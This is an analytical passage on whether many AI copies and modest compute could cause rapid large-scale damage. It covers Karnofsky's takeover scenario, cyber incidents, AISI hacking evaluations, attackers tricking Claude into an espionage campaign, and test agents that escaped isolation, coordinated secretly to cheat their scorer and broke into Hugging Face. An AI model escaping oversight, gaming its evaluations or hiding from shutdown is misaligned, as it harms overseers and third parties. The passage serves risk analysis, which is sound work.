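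However, the same chips produce far more total output when they run many slow copies than when they run fewer fast ones. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, considers 1,000 chips of a kind that a leading AI company might have in 2027, with the combined arithmetic power of 100,000 H100s. They could run 440,000 copies of a model with ten trillion parameters, each writing 45 tokens a second. The owner could instead spread each stored model over ten chips and let only ten copies share it. The chips would then run only 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second, which is 30 times faster, but their total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

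### Vinge's dog

Running a mind faster or making more copies of it won't help if the original mind isn't good enough. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, imagined a dog whose brain worked many times faster than normal and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" (*Technological Singularity*, 1993). The same doubt applies to a thousand dogs that each live for a year, since one fast dog could live all their lives in turn.

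Vinge thought speed alone could let a mind escape confinement. He called a mind that is like a human's but faster "weakly superhuman", and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after a few years of thinking, which would be a few minutes for the captors. "Strong superhumanity" would differ from human intelligence in kind, and he thought it a better guide to what a world of superintelligent machines would be like.

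A dog also lacks the abilities that let people combine their efforts. It can't write down what it has learned, check another dog's reasoning or follow written instructions. People can do all of these, and a person can check a long proof line by line without being able to invent it. Language models can read and write too, so a crowd of them is more like a crowd of people than a pack of dogs. That leaves open whether a crowd of people can match one much better mind.

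The history of science is some evidence, but commenters on *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how to read it. Using four lists of significant advances, one calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals rose by about the same factor, and the commenter guessed that the number of scientists did too. If so, the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total number of advances. The commenter blamed a shortage of attention, because researchers can read only so many papers and mostly read authors whom others already cite.

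Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first graphene experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, involved putting a sheet on a surface and attaching a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment required two sheets separated by another material, wires in exact positions, and the removal of the surface underneath. The first commenter's argument seemed to imply that science would keep its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s, which the graphene researcher doubted.

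Both explanations fit the figures but have different consequences for AI copies. Copies could ease a shortage of attention by reading far more of one another's work than people can, though they would still face the harder problems that remain.

Copies may also repeat one another's work. A manufacturer who doubles the workers, machines and land can at least make twice as many goods, by doing everything twice. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second copy of the same idea is mostly worthless. This is one reason to expect the duplication exponent λ to be below 1. Identical copies of one model seem especially likely to have the same ideas, unless someone gives them different starting points.

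### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that enough copies of an ordinary mind would be dangerous even without superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagined that around 2036 someone builds an AI that can do whatever a person could do by working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it takes 10^30 FLOP and running it takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computing power used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each.

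That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and research ways to run more copies on the same chips. He compared them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

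The numbers come from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, but Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. At her central estimate, the same chips could run 30 million copies. He noted that her central assumptions as a whole would produce more copies than his, because they also raise the computing power needed for training.

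Running the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's argument at 10^14 FLOP/s each would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 30 million H100s at full speed. Dean expected the world to have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Karnofsky therefore gives a reason to think that catastrophe could happen without superintelligence, but not without vast computing power.

Karnofsky expected people to supply the hardware, because running AIs would be profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, much as people planning a revolution avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail. But most of the servers would be in a few places, and humans could shut them down. So the AIs would need what he called a headquarters, property where they could operate without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might exploit security holes to make a company's servers appear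 to be doing normal work.

He also considered a world in which people run only a few AIs and use most chips for other things. A single AI could then break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit some people, earn money and rent more servers. To outsiders, it might look like an investment firm. This version begins with modest hardware, so it supports premise 3 better than the one with 300 million copies, but it has more steps at which someone could notice and stop the AI.

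Karnofsky assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would cooperate against people. He thought competition between companies and governments would offer little protection in that case. If the AIs didn't cooperate, people could use some of the copies to watch the others, and a large population of them would be much less dangerous.

### How many copies existing chips could run

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people's work OpenAI could do with the chips it used to run models, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 could generate each day, in two ways. The chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, allowing for the fact that they do useful arithmetic only 5 to 30 per cent of the time. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate started from the roughly 4 billion messages ChatGPT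 was sending each day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for other software that uses the model, that comes to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates to get a median of 19 trillion.

It then converted tokens into workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would be a day's work for 80 million people. But GPT-5 needs many more tokens than that for some tasks. At 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work, the estimate falls to 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining both methods gave a median of 7 million workers and a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

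Other writers have instead divided the available computing power by that of a brain. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses about 9 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so OpenAI's chips could run about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the two numbers differ only by a factor of 60 or 70. Part of that difference arises because the simulated brains run day and night, while Epoch AI assumes an eight-hour workday. Counted in eight-hour days, the brains would do the work of about 350,000 workers, which reduces the difference to a factor of 20.

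The figure of 7 million workers applies only to tasks that the AI can do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, by contrast, could each do any job that a remote worker can.

Dean's forecast describes one company in late 2027 that would use about 6 per cent of its computing power to run AI researchers. A table in the forecast lists 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. The summary instead gives about a million copies at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed, which would produce more than twice as much text. Even the table's lower figure comes to 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 in 2025. So 600,000 fast copies can write as much as 7 million "workers", and a count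 of copies doesn't show how much they can write unless their speed is also given.

Dean expected the company to use no more than 6 per cent of its computing power to run copies. It would already have plenty of research labour and would gain more by using its scarce chips for experiments, which would get 35 per cent. Dean expected companies to shift in 2028 towards running faster copies rather than more of them, as additional copies became less useful.

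In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world, or the software the copies work with, may respond too slowly for them to use that speed.

#### What one system could command

The largest counts of possible AI copies cover every chip in the world. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient models that anyone can download. Many of those chips don't exist yet, and no single system could use them all.

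The owners of AI chips are rivals and have other uses for them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the companies that build the leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025. Dean estimated that Google and Meta used about 30 per cent of their own chips to develop general AI in 2024, and most of the rest to recommend content to users.

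Suppose one company has a tenth of the chips and uses 44 per cent of them for running models, the share that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. The range of 33 to 171 million agents then falls to 1.5 to 7.5 million. Most of these would be working for customers, who would notice if their agents stopped, so an AI could take over a few per cent of them more easily than all of them.

An AI that has escaped from its developer would have far fewer chips than the developer, but it may not need a large share of the world's chips to run a large workforce. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI implies that an AI can do the work of about 15 people on each H100. With 1,000 stolen or rented H100s, it could do the work of about 15,000 people, more than the 10,000 or so who worked at the leading AI companies in 2025. This figure is very uncertain, as the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range give 800 and 600,000 people.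 It also assumes that the AI can keep its chips as busy as OpenAI's engineers do.

The best-known recent story of an AI takeover, in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts with more hardware than that. Its fictional AI, Sable, runs on 200,000 chips at once. If these are like H100s, they amount to nearly a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2025 and, at 15 workers per chip, could do the work of 3 million people. The story therefore isn't an example of a catastrophe that begins on modest hardware, although Sable is also meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.

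### What repeated tries can achieve

Copies can help without working together at all, if each makes its own attempt at the same problem. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − q, and the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − q)^N. So the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each independent attempt has a small probability q of succeeding, it takes about 0.7/q attempts to get an even chance of at least one success and about 3/q to get a 95 per cent chance.

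| Chance of success per try | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

An AI that fails 999 times out of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 independent attempts. If each attempt takes a million tokens, the total is 3 billion. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips could write 19 trillion tokens a day, which is 3 billion about every 14 seconds. Each copy would still need about five hours to finish its own attempt at 54 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed, so a smaller operator with enough chips to run 3,000 copies at that speed would finish just as soon.

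The formula makes three assumptions, and each of them can fail.

The first is that someone can recognise a success. A program meant to open a locked file either opens it or doesn't, so checking is easy. A plan to persuade a government minister has no such test. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and an imperfect test accepts all the right ones and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the test accepts about 100 right ones and about 1,000 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 9 per cent chance of being right. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion, so the chance doesn't improve.

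The attempts must also be independent, but copies of the same model share its blind spots. Suppose a model can't solve 60 per cent of the problems in some class, and solves each of the rest in 5 per cent of attempts. Its average success rate is 2 per cent, so the formula predicts that 200 attempts at each problem will solve 98 per cent of them. They will actually solve 40 per cent, and further attempts won't solve any more.

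Finally, failed attempts must do the attacker no harm. An attempt to break into a bank can set off an alarm. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and gets the attacker caught with probability c, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is q/(q + c), however many copies the attacker has. If q is 0.1 per cent and c is 1 per cent, that chance is about 9 per cent. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target's software avoids this problem.

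Checking matters even more for tasks with several steps. Suppose a job has five steps and a copy gets each one right a tenth of the time. If only the final result shows whether the job succeeded, one attempt in 100,000 works, and it takes about 69,000 attempts to reach an even chance of success. If the copies can check each step before starting the next, they need about ten attempts per step on average, or 50 for the whole job. So extra copies help most when a task gives clear feedback along the way.

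#### The best of many

Many tasks don't simply succeed or fail. Copies might write a thousand essays or business plans, and the owner would pick the best. If their quality follows a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s (about two-thirds of the results lie within one s of the average), the best of N is roughly

m + s√(2 ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The formula is a little too generous for small numbers. The table has more accurate averages, and translates them into a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

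| Number of tries | Best result, in standard deviations above average | On a scale like IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 149 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 173 |

The first thousand attempts add 49 points, and the next 999,000 add 24. Raising the average helps far more than making more attempts. If a better model's average attempt is two standard deviations higher, the best of its 1,000 attempts will be about 5.2 standard deviations above the weaker model's average. The weaker model would need about 7 million attempts to match it.

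These results are consistent with the earlier formula, because the chance of reaching a given standard falls very quickly as the standard rises. On a bell curve, a result at least three standard deviations above average turns up about once in 740 attempts, and one at least six above turns up about once in a billion. Many copies can therefore make up for a modest lack of ability but not a large one. Extra copies will help more if exceptional results are more common than a bell curve predicts, as they may be in scientific research.

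The owner also has to pick the best attempt. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with real quality, choosing the top-scoring attempt out of 1,000 gains only 1.6 standard deviations on average, instead of 3.2 with a perfect judge. A better judge would then help more than running a million copies.

### Teams of AI agents

Copies can also divide a task, talk to one another and combine their work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether this makes them better. The researchers, who work at Google and MIT, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

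- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the work and checks the results.
- Members of a decentralised team debate with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a manager, but its members can also talk to each other.

Each team had the same tools, instructions and total thinking budget as the single agent. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, shared among the team's members. There were 260 combinations of model, task and team, and results depended heavily on the task.

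| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, compared with single agent | Worst team, compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The financial questions divide easily. One agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and the manager then combines their findings. A single agent has to work through these sources one at a time and runs out of budget before it has studied any of them in depth. Centralised teams did best, with a success rate of 63.1 per cent.

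Crafting in Minecraft is different because each move changes what the next one should be. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into position and crafts the wall. In a team, one agent found the recipe, another checked the supplies and a third did the crafting. Separate agents for the first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could see the supplies. Messages between the agents also used up tokens they needed for thinking.

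Averaged over all the tasks and teams, using more agents changed performance by only −0.3 per cent. Rounds of reasoning increased faster than team size. A single agent took about 7 rounds, a decentralised team 26 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these numbers and projected that a team of ten would need about 157.

They also tried teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Teams using the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven agents and worse with more. Decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. Across all the experiments, teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will add less to any given task as models improve.

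A better model helped more reliably than a bigger team. In the statistical analysis, a one-standard-deviation rise in a model's score on general tests went with a rise of about 13 percentage points in its success rate. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of team size from zero. Of their measures, only a single agent's performance on the task passed both of their stricter statistical checks. On web research, centralised teams that mixed stronger and weaker models scored about 13 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

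This supports Yudkowsky's ranking of quality above numbers, but it tests premise 3 less well, because the teams had no more computing power than the single agent. An AI that acquires more chips can give every copy a full budget. The teams would then waste less of their thinking on messages, though a crafting task would still have only one useful job. The budgets were also less than a twentieth of what GPT-5 uses on an hour-long software task. The software results come from only 20 problems for each combination, so the margin of error is around 20 percentage points.

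Kim and colleagues didn't test repeated tries. Their program combined the independent agents' answers without comparing them or choosing the best, so one good answer among several bad ones could be lost. That may be why independent agents did so badly on web research. If someone can check the answers, as in a search for software flaws, independent copies don't need to exchange messages, so they avoid most of the coordination overhead.

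We also can't infer much from these results about very large groups. The curve for rounds of reasoning comes from small teams in which the number of messages grows as members join. A thousand agents could instead split into groups that report only their findings, or leave notes for whichever agents need them. Hundreds of agents left such notes on a shared message board before the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

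## How much computing rapid damage has taken

Premise 4 is that small, fast actions can set off large damage. Several real events test it, and most of them involved no AI. Here, damage counts as rapid if most of it happens within a day, which is less time than a large organisation usually needs to work out a response. It counts as large-scale if it costs at least a billion dollars or disrupts essential services in more than one country. These thresholds are arbitrary, and the scale they require is far below the human extinction that Yudkowsky has in mind.

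### Events without AI

The fastest case is the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The whole program was 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the early stage. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes.

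After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were making 55 million attempts a second to reach new machines. Growth then slowed because they had filled their victims' internet connections, not because they lacked processing power. Even if each attempt took 1,000 simple operations, the copies, which ran on the victims' own machines, together performed about 5.5 × 10^10 a second, less than a ten-thousandth of what one H100 can do.

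Slammer carried no harmful instructions, but its traffic disrupted Bank of America's cash machines and an emergency call centre in Washington state, and airlines cancelled flights. Many network administrators were blocking the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had reached almost every computer it could infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not have responded fast enough to stop it, and thought the effects would have been far worse if the worm had carried harmful instructions or attacked more popular software.

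The NotPetya malware, which struck on 27 June 2017, did carry harmful instructions. It spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company in updates that customers' computers accepted and installed. It then moved through the internal networks of much larger firms and made their computers unusable. Britain and the United States blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Fortune (2018) reported that the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and put the total damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, according to Supply Chain Dive, and its chairman said that its shipping volume fell by 20 per cent in the meantime.

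The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with a much simpler program. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, whose value follows an index of US share prices. They were worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (2010) by Bart Chilton, one of the regulators. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the firm's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the two US market regulators' full account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), other firms' trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold even faster.

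US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and most prices recovered within half an hour. The selling rule took little more than one multiplication a minute to compute, but it needed $4 billion of contracts to sell, so an AI with no money could not have started the crash this way. US prosecutors later charged a trader who worked from his parents' house near London with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed.

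The largest of these events by number of machines was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to a program that protects Windows computers. The program runs in the core of Windows, so when it tried to read data that wasn't there, the whole computer crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, less than 1 per cent of those that run Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

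| Event | Time to do most of the damage | Reach | Cost | What supplied the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 10 minutes | At least 75,000 computers | No reliable total | Shared software and the victims' machines |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours | Large companies in many countries | About $10 billion | Trusted updates and the victims' networks |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Minutes | US share and futures markets | Nearly $1 trillion, mostly regained that afternoon | Other firms' trading programs |
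| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers | Over $5 billion | Automatic updates to shared software |

All four were rapid. The flash crash counts as large-scale only if losses that lasted for minutes count, and the other three qualify more easily. Premise 4 therefore holds for damage of this size, which took almost no computing power to set off.

However, more computers would not have made these events much bigger, because the number of exposed systems limited them. Slammer stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable machines, and CrowdStrike's update could only crash computers that ran CrowdStrike's software. To do more damage, an AI would have to find a weakness in more widely used software, or many weaknesses at once, and that takes ability or computing power.

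People also repaired nearly all of the damage within days or weeks. Maersk's chairman said the rebuilding would normally have taken six months, but his staff did it in ten days. CrowdStrike's customers had most of their computers working again within a week, although technicians had to repair many by hand. Recovery was possible because the machines were undamaged and somebody still had working copies of the software and data. Maersk's only surviving copy of a database that controlled access to its network was in an office in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect before the malware arrived.

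None of these events came close to threatening civilisation. They give little evidence of what would happen if an attacker also worked to prevent recovery, destroying backups and interfering with repairs for months. A 376-byte program couldn't do that, because it would take continuing thought and many decisions.

### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

In July 2002, the security researcher David Litchfield found the flaw that Slammer later used, and Microsoft issued a patch about six months before the worm appeared. NotPetya relied partly on a flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly found and kept secret until someone leaked it. In both cases, other people had already done the hard work of finding the flaw, and the attackers needed almost no effort to use it.

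The distinction matters for the amount of compute an attack takes, which we can write as

total compute = F + N × e

where F is the compute spent on finding a weakness and learning to exploit it, N is the number of targets, and e is the compute spent on each target. F can be large, because finding a flaw means searching through a great deal of software, but somebody has to spend it only once. For Slammer, e was almost nothing. An AI could therefore do the finding in a data centre and leave the exploiting to any ordinary computer, including those of its victims.

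Defenders can reuse the result of a search too, since one patch works on every copy of the software. But every owner has to install it. At least 75,000 computers still lacked Microsoft's patch six months after its release.

A low e requires all the targets to share a weakness, so that the attacker doesn't have to work out a different approach for each one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the University of Toronto of an experimental worm that uses a language model to plan its approach to each machine. The researchers released the worm on an isolated virtual network. The model was free to download and small enough to run on a single graphics chip, and the worm ran further copies of the model on machines it had taken over. The worm reached half of the network in about five days, whereas Slammer needed less than ten minutes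 to reach nine-tenths of a far larger population.

Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to the hundreds of times the worm must call its model for each target. If it made 300 calls of 1,000 tokens each per target, reaching 75,000 machines would take 22.5 billion tokens. A gaming card might produce 1,500 tokens a second at best, and at that rate the work would take nearly six months. By Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, OpenAI's chips could produce as many tokens in under two minutes. A lack of computing power would therefore slow this kind of worm a great deal at first, but less and less as it took over machines with graphics chips.

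The test network was an easy target because it had no internal barriers, which Guan and colleagues say would have substantially limited the worm's reach. On the other hand, they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and they expect faster chips and more efficient models to shorten the five days. The worm used only weaknesses that were already public, so F was small as well.

### How success rises with the token budget

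The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how much thinking an AI needs to carry out a simulated cyberattack. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI gave seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The researchers varied the number of tokens each model could use.

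Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a limit. The operator needed a larger budget but no special skill to get this gain.

Better models made a bigger difference than larger token budgets. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. A 59 per cent improvement would have taken GPT-4o only from 1.7 steps to 2.7. This is some of the best direct evidence for premise 2, that ability matters more than computing power. But the evidence covers only a tenfold range of compute, and Opus 4.6 presumably took far more compute to train than GPT-4o.

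More capable models also seem to gain more from extra compute. In later AISI tests, described in *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. The researchers measured how long a skilled person would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, so 20 times the compute allowed tasks about seven times as long.

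No model completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. By Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5, that many tokens would take one H100 GPU between three hours and four days, and a small company could afford that much computing.

The computing needed grows quickly with the length of the task. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. By the same figures, a billion tokens would take one H100 between four days and four and a half months. An attack that would take a team of experts a year would need many times more computing.

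Extra tokens, like repeated tries, help most when the model can check its own work. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. An attack that depends on persuading people, or on events outside the computer, may therefore gain less from more computing than the hacking results suggest.

The simulations are also easier than real attacks. AISI says they lack security features that real networks have. When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed one of them in 2026, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks after someone had gained access to them. Models have done worse on industrial equipment. In tests up to February 2026, the newest ones completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps in a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and never more than three.

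### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks show what happens when there are defenders. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming agent, Claude Code. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a group working for the Chinese state. The group tricked Claude into believing it was testing security for a legitimate firm, and directed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

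Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Several copies of Claude worked in groups and attacked several targets at the same time. This made the operators more productive, but they still had to check everything, because Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret.

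Anthropic did not publish how many copies of Claude ran or how much computing power they used. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests a second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several a second. The corrected rate would take far less computing power. If Claude made five requests a second and wrote 500 tokens for each, it produced 2,500 tokens a second, less than half the rate Nvidia lists for one GB200 chip running DeepSeek R1.

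But Claude read much more than it wrote. If it also had to process 50,000 tokens of input for each request, the calculations would take 25 to 150 H100s running at full speed. Real chips run well below full speed, so more would be needed, but companies reduce the work by saving the results for text a model has already read. The campaign probably needed at most a few thousand chips at its busiest, and possibly far fewer.

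The attackers stole information, and Anthropic reported no damage to the victims' systems. Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It could ban the accounts only because the attackers were using its chips rather than running a model of their own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The exercises ran in an environment that was meant to be isolated from the internet. Tens of thousands of agents were working on them, and many had received one that was impossible to solve as instructed. Some agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

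OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main aim was to learn how OpenAI's software would score the exercises so they could cheat.

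The agents made their first real progress against Hugging Face early on 11 July, and by that afternoon they were running their own programs on its servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in, and more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board took part. They organised much faster than people usually do, but the attack was far slower than Slammer.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. That is an average of one action every 25 seconds over the five days from 9 to 13 July. The attack therefore succeeded by trying many things, as a large number of copies can, and not by sending a flood of traffic. Hugging Face said that AI agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster.

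The damage was small. OpenAI said the agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords and keys that the agents had reached.

This may understate what the agents could have done. Whenever they used commands that could have destroyed something in Hugging Face's cloud systems, they chose a setting that only simulates the result, a company researcher told Fortune. Agents that wanted to cause harm would not have been so careful. OpenAI didn't notice the suspicious activity until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then the agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own research systems.

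Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute the agents used, because the company removed some of the figures from the researchers' account. Most of the agents' records were very long, often many millions of tokens, which allows a rough estimate. If 1,200 agents used 10 million tokens each, and each token took as much computation as a GPT-5 token, the work would have occupied about 10 to 330 H100s for five days. The research model may be larger than GPT-5, which would raise the estimate. Counting all the tens of thousands of agents in the tests would raise the estimate to hundreds or thousands of H100s, still less than 1 per cent of the 1.1 million that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had in 2025.

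The larger number may be the fairer one, because the agents that made the crucial discoveries were a small part of a much larger group. An operator who ran only 1,200 agents might not have made the same lucky discoveries. Wijk and colleagues also think that the group did some things that no single agent could have, partly because some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others.

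The defenders also used a lot of AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly with language models, then ran a model on its own hardware to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. It had to use a downloadable model because the safety filters on commercial ones blocked its requests, which contained records of real attacks. The three investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on GPT-5.6 Sol in six days to analyse what the agents had done, and warned that the model's analysis was often unreliable.

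### Whose computers the attackers used

In both AI cases, the attackers depended on hardware owned by a large AI company, which could shut the attackers down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped running at once, including all of the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. Activity on the message board fell sharply, more than a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

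This dependence may not last. AISI estimated in 2026 that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best commercial ones on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. It cautioned that this gap might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability, including Mythos Preview's. A small firm can rent a server that runs the strongest of these downloadable models, and the Toronto worm ran on a single chip. But that worm succeeded only against a network without internal barriers, and nobody has yet reported a downloadable model causing damage on the scale of NotPetya.

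## Delays that more thinking cannot remove

Slammer, NotPetya and the flash crash spread through machines and markets that already existed. An attacker who needs something that hasn't been made yet, or a fact that nobody has measured, has to wait while someone makes it or runs the experiment. More processing power can't make cells divide faster or concrete set sooner. Many of the worst harms seem to require this kind of wait, since crashed computers alone probably wouldn't kill everyone or give an AI lasting control of a country.

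Amdahl's law applies to whole projects as well as to programs. If a tenth of a project's time is spent on physical waiting, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. Suppose a project takes human researchers a year, including 36.5 days of waiting for deliveries and experiments. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would finish in 69 days. One that thinks 10,000 times as fast, a speed that Yudkowsky and Soares consider possible, would finish in 36.5 days and 47 minutes, and thinking even faster could save at most those 47 minutes.

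These delays make it harder to believe the damage would be rapid, but they also make vast computing power less necessary. An AI that thinks at 100 times human speed finishes the same project in about 40 days, only three days later than one that thinks 100 times faster still. An attacker waiting for a chemical reaction gains little from a bigger data centre, and limits on chips would barely slow that attacker down.

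### Why critics expect long waits

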